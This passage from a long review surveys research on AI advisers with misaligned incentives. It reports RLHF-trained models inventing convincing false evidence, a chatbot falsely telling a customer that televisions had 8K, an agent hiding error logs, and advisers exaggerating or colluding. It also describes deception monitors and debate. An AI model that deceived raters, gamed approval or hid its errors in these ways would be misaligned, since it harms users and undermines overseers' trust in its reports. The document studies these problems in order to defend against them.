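Real raters' beliefs are much harder to specify, since they differ between people and nobody has a belief about every state of a complex computer system. But *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that ordinary RLHF also models the rater's beliefs, by assuming that they match the facts. When they don't, the values RLHF infers are those of G_obs.

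### Why the rater's view matters more here than in persuasion

In persuasion theory, the AI's goal is fixed, and a doctor with better evidence can only limit how often the AI achieves it. An AI trained on the doctor's approval instead gets its goal from what she can see during training. Suppose a follow-up test shows which treated patients had been healthy, and she no longer approves of treatment for them. Recommending treatment for everyone now earns approval for 30 patients, while following the scan earns it for 97, so training produces an AI that follows the scan.

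If the hospital introduces the test only after training ends, the AI still recommends treatment for everyone. The test can help the doctor discount the AI's advice, as in persuasion theory, but it cannot change the AI's goal unless the developer retrains the AI.

A developer can also use this reasoning to predict the direction of the bias, because training favours mistakes that raters cannot see. If the reasoning is correct, letting raters see more should change what the adviser learns. Several experiments provide evidence on this.

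### A disputed experiment

For some time, the best-known evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead people came from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a version of Llama 2 to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and a version of DeepSeek-Coder to write programs. Each had about 7 billion parameters. They used two reward models for the questions, one based on general preferences between chatbots and the other on judgements of answers to such questions. The reward for programs depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

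The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely improved correctness, but the judges approved of the outputs more often. The last two columns cover tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
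| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

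In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code for the question task. The code cut the stories, which average about 5,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words), to fewer than 500. According to a check with GPT-4o, this removed the information needed to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

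Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving the full story to both the AI and the reward model. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but removed the story text, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in learning, but the other changes also helped prevent the fall in accuracy seen in the original setup.

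In another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues replied that people with little time can't check long articles either, so withholding the story from the reward model was realistic. That is a fair reason to limit the judge, but it doesn't justify limiting the adviser too. In Lang and colleagues' model, the AI sees the state and the rater does not. In the question task, the AI usually couldn't find the answer either, and could earn a higher score only by arguing better. The task is therefore weak evidence about advisers that know more than their raters.

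The programming result is better supported. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this and the other faults explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the study with human judges for either task. They also accept that approval can reward an adviser for misleading people, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

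### Rating advice after the outcome

Lang and colleagues leave out the case in which an AI tells raters how its own work turned out. But an adviser can raise its rating by saying things that make a person too optimistic about a choice she has not yet tested. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem and proposes showing raters the consequences before they rate.

A conversation with an AI adviser can be valued in two ways. Its *foresight value* is what the user expects to gain, given what she believes after the conversation. Its *hindsight value* is her expected gain according to an estimate of what will happen that does not depend on what the AI told her. An AI can raise the foresight value by exaggerating, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading her to a better choice. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a second model simulates the user's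 choice and its outcome before the conversation is rated, so nobody has to suffer the consequences of bad advice.

In the main test by Liang and colleagues, a chatbot advises a customer on three products whose features only the chatbot can see. The customer scores 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if her purchase lacks a feature she requires. If it has the feature, her score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. They trained small Llama models on comparisons made by a larger one standing in for human raters. When the larger model gave its ratings right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's score fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although neither did. A chatbot trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome told her that none of the three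 products had it.

The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who each shopped for a product with an assigned requirement. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
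| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's average score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots got about the same first ratings, but people who used the one trained on immediate ratings would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. The participants weren't spending their own money and chose from prepared replies, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to real shops. The effects are in the direction the theory predicts, and here the chatbot did know the facts that the customer lacked.

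Liang and colleagues note that an AI has no incentive to distort a simulation that doesn't depend on its words, even if the simulation is inaccurate. But if the simulation overrates a product, the chatbot still learns to recommend it. Hindsight can also be incomplete. People who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not mark down a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase. Similarly, a doctor who learns only whether her patients recover cannot tell which treatments were needless.

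### Checking the whole record

If people don't have time to inspect everything an AI did, another AI might do it for them. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train an agent together with a *monitor* that reads the full record of the agent's actions. The monitor either describes a deception or reports that there is none, and a fixed *verifier* checks this claim. Ideally, the verifier gives a score of c for correctly exposing a deception, 0 for correctly reporting that there was none, and −c for anything else. The monitor is trained to maximise this score, while the agent receives its ordinary reward minus λ times the score.

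If the verifier is always right and some truly optimal policy is honest, the agent has no reason to deceive as long as the expected penalty exceeds what it gains from being overrated. In the CUDA example, hiding errors makes the agent's work look 1 point better than logging them honestly, so an average penalty above 1 point would make hiding unprofitable. The verifier can also make some mistakes. A correct claim should score at least c more than an incorrect one, and this order cannot reverse if every score is off by less than c/2 on average. The remaining penalties must still be large enough.

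Li and colleagues tested the method on versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It outperformed the strongest alternatives by 26% at reducing deception in a role-playing task. On the share of tasks completed without deception, it outperformed them by 15.3% in web search and 39.8% in online shopping. The improvement persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger agent. However, all of these models are far smaller than today's leading commercial systems.

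A monitor of this kind can find a suppressed error message because the command that suppressed it appears in the record. It would have more trouble with the medical AI, whose record shows the scan and the recommendation but not whether the patient was sick. If the monitor cannot read the scan better than the AI, someone still has to find out which patients needed treatment.

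## Does consulting several advisers help?

A doctor who cannot check an AI's reading of a scan can ask a second AI to read it too. If the two systems have opposing biases, competition can lead them to reveal all their information. If they share a bias, or if each company designs its system as though the doctor will consult only that one, the second opinion may not help her at all.

### Biases that cancel

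Suppose 60 of the doctor's 100 patients do better on drug A and 40 on drug B, and only the AI advisers can tell which drug is better for each patient. Her payoff is 1 for each patient who receives the right drug. Each drug's maker supplies an adviser, whose payoff is the doctor's plus 2 for every prescription of the maker's drug. Each adviser's payoff is therefore highest when she prescribes its maker's drug to everyone.

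Neither adviser helps her on its own. Without advice, she prescribes A to everyone and is right for 60 patients, so A's adviser does best by saying nothing. Like the treatment-seeking AI, B's adviser recommends B for the 40 patients who need it and for 40 who do not, and she is again right for 60.

When she has both advisers, their biases cancel. Exactly one of them collects the extra 2 for each patient, so the average of their payoffs is always the doctor's payoff plus 1. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina and colleagues use rival drug companies to illustrate a general condition of this kind. Let v_i(a, ω) be adviser i's utility and u(a, ω) the user's. There must be weights w_i, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action a and state ω,

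|Σ_i w_i v_i(a, ω) + c − u(a, ω)| ≤ ε.

The smaller the error ε, the closer some combination of the advisers' goals comes to hers. In the drug example, the weights are one half each, though the doctor does not need to know them, c is −1 and ε is 0. If B's maker gained 4 from each prescription instead of 2, the biases would still cancel with weights of 2/3 for A's adviser and 1/3 for B's.

### Why one adviser always gains from honesty

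Suppose each company fixes its adviser's rule. The doctor then evaluates both advisers and uses only the better one. The companies care about what she prescribes, whichever adviser she uses. The table gives the payoffs per 100 patients.

| What the doctor hears | Correct decisions | A's adviser | B's adviser | Both advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 260 | 60 | 320 |
| The rule B's adviser would use on its own | 60 | 100 | 220 | 320 |
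| The truth | 100 | 220 | 180 | 400 |

If she hears nothing, B's adviser gains by telling the truth. If she follows B's exaggerated rule, A's adviser gains by telling the truth. Collina and colleagues prove that something similar happens whenever their condition holds:

1. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which the doctor was right for fewer than 100 patients.
2. If either adviser switched to full honesty, she would choose that adviser, because it would offer her more than the other.
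3. In equilibrium, neither adviser can gain by switching. Honesty therefore cannot raise either adviser's payoff, so it cannot raise their total.
4. The total is always 200 plus twice the number of correct decisions, so honesty does raise it. This contradicts step 3, and no such equilibrium exists.

The general proof uses a weighted total and compares the user's payoff with what a perfectly aligned adviser could give her. The condition's error, ε, can enter on both sides of the comparison, so her payoff is at least what that adviser could give her minus 2ε.

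Collina and colleagues prove the same bound for a user who talks to all the advisers before deciding, but they need an extra assumption. It is enough to assume that one honest adviser could tell her the best action. Without this assumption, she might combine an honest adviser's messages with what the others said, so her decision could depend on which adviser had switched to honesty, and the proof could not add up the advisers' payoffs. The selection version avoids this problem because she listens to only one adviser.

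Their remaining result covers a user who makes mistakes. In every round of conversation, she reports her honest estimate of each action's value. She then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(λ × estimated value), so a larger λ means fewer mistakes. An aligned adviser now has to teach her only roughly how good each action is. She loses at most ln(number of actions)/λ in value from random mistakes, plus a term for her estimation errors.

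To bound those errors, the paper assumes that her information and the advisers' are substitutes, so that learning one makes the other less useful. The bound is very loose. Suppose she has two actions and wants to estimate their values to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 5% chance of failure. By the paper's formulas, she would need about 120 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee that accuracy. Real conversations may converge much faster, but the theorem does not show that they will.

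All three results depend on each adviser responding to the others. If each company designed its adviser as if it were the doctor's only one, A's would say nothing and B's would exaggerate. Even if the doctor listened to both, she would be right for only 60 patients. Collina and colleagues give a similar example with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, in which the judge does no better than without advice.

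### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of imperfect advisers can match a person's preferences. For ETHICS, a set of moral scenarios, they used GPT-4.1 mini with a common-sense prompt to stand in for the person. They created 100 artificial advisers by having a model rephrase that prompt, and each adviser scored the same 1,000 scenarios. For the MovieLens film ratings, they compared 100 such advisers with average ratings from real viewers.

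The best weighted combination of advisers cut mean squared error by about 52% on ETHICS and 75% on MovieLens, compared with the best single adviser. A simple average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single adviser. The researchers also compared nine language models' answers to opinion polls with those of 50 people from each of four survey panels. The best weighted combination again came closer to people's answers than any one model.

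This supports the idea that a varied group of advisers can together approximate someone's goals better than any one of them. It is much weaker evidence about real providers, because rephrased prompts produce random differences in judgement, whereas a provider's bias may come from what it sells. The tests also measure average error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error for any action and state. Halving the average could still leave a large error on the decision where a provider has most at stake.

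In a separate test, the researchers computed equilibria for small problems with up to five or six advisers. The user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and usually better. In most cases, adding a second adviser significantly improved the user's outcome. These simulations test the theorem for advisers that optimise perfectly, so they do not show how companies would behave.

### Shared biases and collusion

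If both advisers earned the extra 2 from drug A, no weights would remove the bias. Both could stay silent, the doctor would prescribe A to everyone, and neither adviser would gain by speaking.

Even rival drug makers share a bias if the doctor can also prescribe nothing, because both gain from prescriptions. The average of their payoffs then favours prescribing a drug by 1 point. The smallest possible ε is 0.5, so the share of correct decisions guaranteed by the theorem, 1 − 2ε, falls to zero, although the doctor may do better.

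Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could also hold if developers all aim for the user's goals but miss in different directions. If the errors are independent and average to zero, enough advisers will satisfy it. With two actions and two states, their formula requires 254 advisers to be 95% sure that ε is at most 0.1. But developers who train their advisers on the approval of similar raters may give them the same errors, and adding more such advisers would not help.

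The proofs cover only cases where one adviser changes its rule at a time, so they do not rule out collusion. The condition gives some protection against it. If the condition holds exactly, any agreement that hurts the user also lowers the weighted total of the advisers' payoffs, so at least one adviser with a positive weight ends up worse off.

Side payments can remove this protection. Suppose B's maker gains 5 from each prescription and A's maker still gains 2. Compared with honesty, B's exaggerated rule raises the payoff of B's adviser by 160 and lowers that of A's adviser by 120. B's maker could pay A's maker 140 to keep A's adviser silent, and both companies would be better off than under honesty.

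### What the user has to know

The guarantees assume that advisers are committed to their rules and that the user can work out how useful each rule is to her. To do this, the doctor needs to find out which drug was right for patients in an evaluation. If she judges only how convincing the advice sounds, competition may reward persuasive advice rather than useful advice.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, give some evidence of this. They trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Harmful content became more common in nine out of ten comparisons. For example, under one training method, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, but Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The audiences saw only the competing messages and had no way to learn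 which writer had served them better in the past.

Providers may also be unable to find an equilibrium. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that finding one is PPAD-hard in general, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Even computing one adviser's best response to the others is NP-hard. Full disclosure, when it is possible, is always an equilibrium and takes no calculation to find. Collina and colleagues cite work by Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica showing that if two advisers both reveal everything, neither can change what the user learns by changing its own rule. But providers may not reach this equilibrium, and if advisers share a bias, silence can be an equilibrium too.

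*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the selection result to users with different goals. If providers can adapt their models to each user, a similar condition protects every user. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, the advisers may reveal almost nothing in equilibrium, because a provider may withhold information from everyone to prevent a few users from acting on it. Personalisation helps here because it makes providers compete for each user separately, even though it often looks like a tool for manipulation.

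### Debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AIs that know more than they do. A debater gains only if the judge picks its answer, so the game is zero-sum.

The weighted-combination condition does not cover debate, because the debaters' payoffs depend on who wins, not on what is true. Debate relies on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. This can fail if a dishonest debater splits a false claim into many parts and neither side can find the faulty one. For example, an AI might claim that a program is safe because each of its 50 functions is safe. If one function is unsafe, a critic that has to name it would lose if it could not find it.

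*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, changes the critic's job. One AI, the *prover*, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each is true, such as a 98% chance that each function is safe. The prover can win only by showing that an estimate is too high or too low, and it cannot do this if it does not know where the fault is either. The paper proves that against any prover, some estimator can give probabilities that the prover cannot tell apart from the truth. The proof assumes idealised players, so it gives little evidence about whether training would produce such an estimator.

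In experiments, debate has tended to help when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but has been less reliable when the judge could see everything. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied this harder case using programming problems and logic puzzles. One AI proposed an answer, a second agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears only from the AI that proposed the answer.

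Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no significant difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them, though this explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings. Further rounds of argument after a single independent critique brought no measurable improvement.

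In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on both people and AI judges, in experiments with 507 participants. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate, and then chose again. By design, about half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

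| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped people more than consultancy did, but individual judges still ended only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on these rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not significant either.

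### An adviser that expects a second opinion

A customer who asks a company's chatbot about insurance may then check with her own AI assistant and average the two answers. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) study an adviser that can predict what the assistant will say but does not know whether the customer will ask it. She treats each answer as a noisy estimate and weights it by how much she trusts the source, without trying to work out the adviser's strategy.

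Suppose the adviser wants a client to buy 100 units of insurance cover. Her own first guess is also 100, but her assistant will recommend 80. Without the assistant, she gives the adviser's answer and her own guess equal weight. If she consults the assistant, she gives its recommendation half the total weight and the other two a quarter each.

| Chance she asks her assistant | Adviser recommends | She buys if she does not ask | She buys if she asks | Adviser's average squared error |
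|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | – | 0 |
| 50% | 108 | 104 | 92 | 40 |
| 67% | 113 | 107 | 93 | 44 |
| 90% | 128 | 114 | 97 | 28 |
| 100% | 140 | – | 100 | 0 |

The adviser exaggerates in the opposite direction from the assistant, and does so more when the person is more likely to consult the assistant. If she is certain to consult it, the adviser can cancel the assistant's influence completely. The adviser does worst when she might or might not consult the assistant, because it must give the same recommendation in both cases.

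In general, let p be the chance that she asks, and t the assistant's weight divided by the combined weight of the adviser and her own guess. Let r be the adviser's target and s the assistant's answer. The adviser's smallest possible average squared error is

p(1 − p)t²(r − s)² / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p],

which is largest when p = 1 − 1/(t + 2).

When a customer always asks an assistant for a second opinion, the adviser can exaggerate its recommendation to offset the assistant's answer. If the right amount of cover is 80 and the adviser's commission leads it to aim for 100, the second opinion therefore gives her no protection. If the right amount is 100, the exaggeration corrects for the assistant's mistake, but customers who do not ask the assistant end up with too much cover. The second opinion protects her better when the adviser cannot predict it, since the adviser can offset only the part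 it expects.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 participants, using prepared recommendations labelled as coming from a company's AI or a personal one. When participants saw both, they gave a weight of 0.37 to the company's AI, 0.28 to the personal AI and 0.35 to their own first guess in their final forecasts. Small obstacles reduced the use of second opinions. Participants obtained the personal AI's advice in 51% of rounds when they had to type a four-character code, and in 20% when they had eight seconds to type ten characters.

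The researchers then made the company's AI err as much as the personal AI, but in the opposite direction. The final forecasts had an average error of 24.9, compared with 30.3 for unadjusted advice, though the 95% interval for the difference ran from 15.4 points better to 4.5 points worse.

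## Do people follow recommendations as the theory assumes?

People respond to advice in the direction the theory predicts, but much less sharply. In the theory, the doctor follows "treat" whenever the chance that the patient is sick is at least one half, and otherwise ignores it. In experiments, people become more likely to follow a recommendation as it gets more informative, but few switch at exactly that point, and many overweight their own evidence. Depending on the direction of these errors, an adviser with its own goal may have to let people benefit somewhat from its advice, or may be able to make them worse off than without advice.

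### The doctor's problem in a laboratory

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, ran an experiment almost identical to the doctor's problem. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. One participant, the adviser, sent a message about the colour to another, who guessed it. The guesser earned $2 for a correct guess, while the adviser earned $2 whenever the guess was red.

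The adviser first chose a rule that set the probability of each message for each ball colour, and the guesser saw this rule. The adviser then saw the ball and could secretly revise the rule. With probability ρ, the computer ignored the revision and used the original rule, so ρ measures how committed the adviser was. Advisers could send any message in half of the conditions, while in the rest they could not misstate the ball's colour but could send a blank message. The 384 participants, all undergraduates at New York University, each played 25 rounds with randomly changing partners, and the analysis covers the last ten.

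To measure how much the advisers revealed, Fréchette and colleagues calculated the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect Bayesian would have made from the messages. A correlation of 0 means the messages were useless to such a guesser, and 1 means they revealed the colour.

| Commitment (ρ) | Any message allowed: predicted | Observed | False colours banned: predicted | Observed |
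|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment made advisers more informative when they could lie and less informative when they could not, as the theory predicts. When they could lie and ρ was 80%, their original rules had a correlation of 0.43 with the ball's colour. The correlation was only 0.02 for their revised rules, as advisers who saw a blue ball were much less honest than they had promised to be.

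Guessers relied less on the published rule when it was less likely to apply. When ρ was 100% and an adviser said "red", people were 40 percentage points more likely to guess red if the rule implied a chance of red above one half than if it implied a lower chance. When ρ was 20%, so that the rule rarely applied, the difference was 6 points. But perfect Bayesians would have shown a 100-point difference when ρ was 100%.

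Most guessers behaved as if they had a personal threshold and guessed red when the chance of red was above it. These thresholds varied. If a doctor follows "treat" when the chance of sickness is at least 40%, although her threshold should be 50%, the treatment-seeking AI can recommend treatment for all 30 sick patients in 100 and for 45 healthy ones. She is then right for 55 patients, compared with 70 if she had no AI. If another doctor requires a 60% chance, the AI can add only 20 healthy patients, and she is right for 80. The obedience constraint therefore doesn't guarantee that advice cannot hurt on average when people are too easily persuaded. People who are harder to persuade than the theory assumes do better than it predicts.

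The ban on false colours helped more than the theory predicts. A fully committed adviser who cannot lie could send a blank message for every red ball and half of the blue ones. The blank message would then have the same effect as a false "red", and the ban would make no difference. In practice, the correlation was 0.77 with the ban and 0.34 without it. An earlier version of the paper, by Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), traces much of this gap to advisers who behaved as if they had no commitment. When they could lie and ρ was 80%, about 30% of their strategies amounted to saying "red" whatever the colour, both before and after seeing the ball. With lying banned, the same mistake leads an adviser to reveal everything. The extra protection therefore came partly from errors that a well-optimised AI might not make.

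### Leaving a safety margin

The theory's best rule leaves the decision maker indifferent, and in practice indifferent people do not reliably do what the adviser wants. In the 2019 version, Fréchette and colleagues estimated how guessers responded at full commitment and worked out which rule would have earned an adviser the most. That rule's messages have a correlation of 0.60 with the ball's colour, compared with 0.50 for the theoretical rule. Under it, the adviser says "red" for about 37% of blue balls instead of half of them, so a "red" message is right 57% of the time.

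Economists often model such behaviour as *noisy response*, in which people make small mistakes often and large ones rarely. Suppose the doctor treats with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−λ(2p − 1))),

where p is her posterior for sickness, 2p − 1 is how much better treating is than not treating, and λ is again higher for people who make fewer mistakes. With λ = 10, she treats half the time when p is 0.5 and 92% of the time when it is 0.625.

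| Patients for whom the AI recommends treatment | Patients treated | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|
| 30 sick, 30 healthy | 30 | 70 |
| 30 sick, 18 healthy | 44 | 81 |

The first rule is best for the AI if the person it advises never makes mistakes, and the second is best if she responds noisily. Because she is unreliable, the AI has to leave slack in the obedience constraint to get her to act, and she makes 11 more correct decisions as a result. This benefit depends on the AI knowing how she responds. On average, the advisers in the experiment left no slack and revealed even less than the theoretical rule would have.

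### Fact-checking with an AI

People also make poor use of advice from an AI with no motive to exaggerate. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked online participants to judge whether statements were true, given GPT-4o's estimate of the probability. They first measured how often people were right at each value of the estimate, then used these rates to predict the results of five ways of dividing the work, and tested the predictions. Their plan for the second round, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), proposed having 2,000 people check eight statements under each arrangement.

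When the AI was confident, people who saw its estimate were right significantly less often than they would have been by simply accepting it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute at least 7.7% of participants' wrong answers to errors in combining the evidence. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this had little effect on the quality of their own evidence.

The five arrangements gave these results:

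- If people had to make every decision, they did significantly better with the AI's estimate than without it.
- A signal with only three levels, such as "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", worked about as well as the exact estimate.
- The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest, along with its estimates.
- Leaving out the estimates in those remaining cases made no detectable difference.

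All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. This suggests that designers can measure how people respond to advice and use the measured curve in place of the obedience constraint, without assuming that people are Bayesian. The method works only if people respond to a given estimate the same way after the designer changes the policy. An adviser with its own goal could also use the method, measuring how often people act on each message and exaggerating accordingly.

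People contribute less to accuracy as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best arrangement would still send a substantial share of cases to people, but would be barely more accurate than leaving every case to the AI.

### Is it a mistake to discount a confident AI?

Participants gave too little weight to confident estimates. This under-reaction resembles the trust region that protects a decision maker from a misaligned adviser. Dworczak and Smolin suggest that their model could explain *extreme-belief aversion*, people's reluctance to believe that something is very likely or very unlikely. On this view, under-reaction may be a sensible precaution, even though it would look like an error in an experiment with an honest AI.

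The fact-checking results do not fit this explanation well. Someone using a trust region limits the AI's influence but combines the limited report correctly with her own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues instead found that participants responded about as strongly as they should to the AI, but too strongly to their own evidence. This overconfidence would remain even if they fully trusted the system.

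Radiologists seem to make different mistakes. *Marginal Revolution*'s *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a working paper by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz. They found that radiologists partly underweight the AI's information relative to their own and ignore the overlap between the two. Unless someone can correct these mistakes, the best system usually gives a case to either the radiologist or the AI, not both.

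People can rely too much on an AI if they ignore the overlap between its evidence and their own. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, study people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they know, even when both rest on the same evidence. In the example of the doctor whose examination is right 80% of the time, 24 of every 38 patients with a positive finding are sick, or 63%. If an AI reads her notes and reports the same finding, and she counts it as a second, independent examination, she wrongly raises her estimate that the patient is sick from 63% to 87%.

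The stricter doctor, who treats only at 75% or more, would now treat all 38 patients when she should treat none. By her standard, a needless treatment is as bad as three missed ones, so the 14 needless and 6 missed treatments are as bad as 48 missed ones. Without the AI, she would have missed 30. The AI has no goal of its own here, and none of its output is false. Its recommendation adds no information and therefore fails the obedience constraint, but she follows it anyway.

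### Recommendations or probabilities?

A plain recommendation can help someone who under-reacts to probabilities. Suppose an AI gives 20 patients a 90% chance of being sick, 20 a 60% chance and 60 a 10% chance. A doctor who under-reacts might treat only patients whose figure is at least 65%. She then treats only the first group and is right for 80 of the 100 patients on average. If the AI instead just recommends treating the first two groups, those patients have an average chance of 75%, which is above her threshold. She therefore treats both groups and is right for 84 on average, as many as a perfect Bayesian would be with the exact figures.

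The treatment-seeking AI uses the same technique when it mixes healthy patients with sick ones, but here it benefits the doctor.

The evidence on which format works better is mixed. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) found that a two-level signal, which amounts to a recommended action, did better than full disclosure. The people they studied knew nothing relevant that the AI did not, so letting the AI decide would have been better still. In the fact-checking experiment, people had useful evidence of their own, and showing them the AI's exact estimate worked best because the measured accuracy curve was convex. Replacing estimates of 60% and 80% with a single report of 70%, for example, would have lowered people's average accuracy.

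### When the best decision is not the best advice

An adviser that shares a person's goal may still need to recommend something other than the best action, because the person may follow only part of the advice. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a field experiment at a car-parts retailer in which merchants overrode 71% of a tool's recommendations. The overrides lowered profitability by 5.77% on average but helped with products whose sales were growing.

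Their model assumes that a person follows each recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what she usually does. The following medical example uses their numbers, multiplied by 100. A doctor can give her usual treatment or a new one, and the new one works only with a follow-up she doesn't usually provide.

| What the doctor does | Value |
|---|---|
| Usual treatment | 50 |
| New treatment, correct follow-up | 55 |
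| New treatment, her usual follow-up | −45 |

The best decision is the new treatment with the correct follow-up. Suppose the AI recommends both steps and she follows each recommendation half the time. Half of her patients get the usual treatment, a quarter get the new treatment with the correct follow-up, and a quarter get the new treatment with the wrong one. The average value is

0.5 × 50 + 0.25 × 55 + 0.25 × (−45) = 27.5.

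The person being advised would have got 50 without the AI, so the AI should recommend the usual treatment unless she follows its advice more than 95% of the time. Recommending the new treatment satisfies the obedience constraint only if she can rely on herself to follow the next recommendation too. An analyst who checks each step assuming she will obey at all later steps would miss this problem.

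Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any degree θ to which a person follows advice, strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which recommending the best decisions does arbitrarily worse than existing practice. An adviser that takes θ into account never does worse than existing practice, because it can always recommend existing practice. They show that finding the best such advice is no harder than solving an ordinary planning problem of the same kind. This advice remains best even if the person chooses when to disobey in the most harmful way, as long as she follows it to at least degree θ.

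Following the AI only some of the time can also help when its plan is flawed. If the doctor's usual follow-up to the new treatment were worth 155 instead of −45, following the AI half the time would average 77.5, which is better than always or never following it.

The model treats θ as fixed and does not explain why people disobey. A doctor may disobey because she cannot learn how good the AI is. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite work by de Véricourt and Gurkan on a decision maker who sees results only when she acts, such as by ordering a biopsy. Even if she is rational, she may never find out how accurate the machine is and may keep overruling it indefinitely.

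Changing the advice can also make people more willing to follow it. At Alibaba's warehouses, researchers altered the recommended box size for orders where packers were likely to overrule the system. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that this reduced non-adherence by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

### When to give no advice

Sometimes an adviser does better to stay silent. In *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024), an expert makes an initial decision, receives advice from an AI and then makes a final choice. The advice can improve her decision only if it contradicts her, and resolving the disagreement takes her time.

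An AI's recommendations can make a person's decisions worse even if the AI is right more often than she is. Suppose they disagree about 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 60 of them. If she accepts 40% of its correct recommendations and 70% of its wrong ones, she corrects 24 mistakes and makes 28 new ones. She would make fewer mistakes in these cases without the recommendations, which also take time to consider. She might accept wrong recommendations more often than correct ones if, for example, the AI sounds most confident where she is least able to check it.

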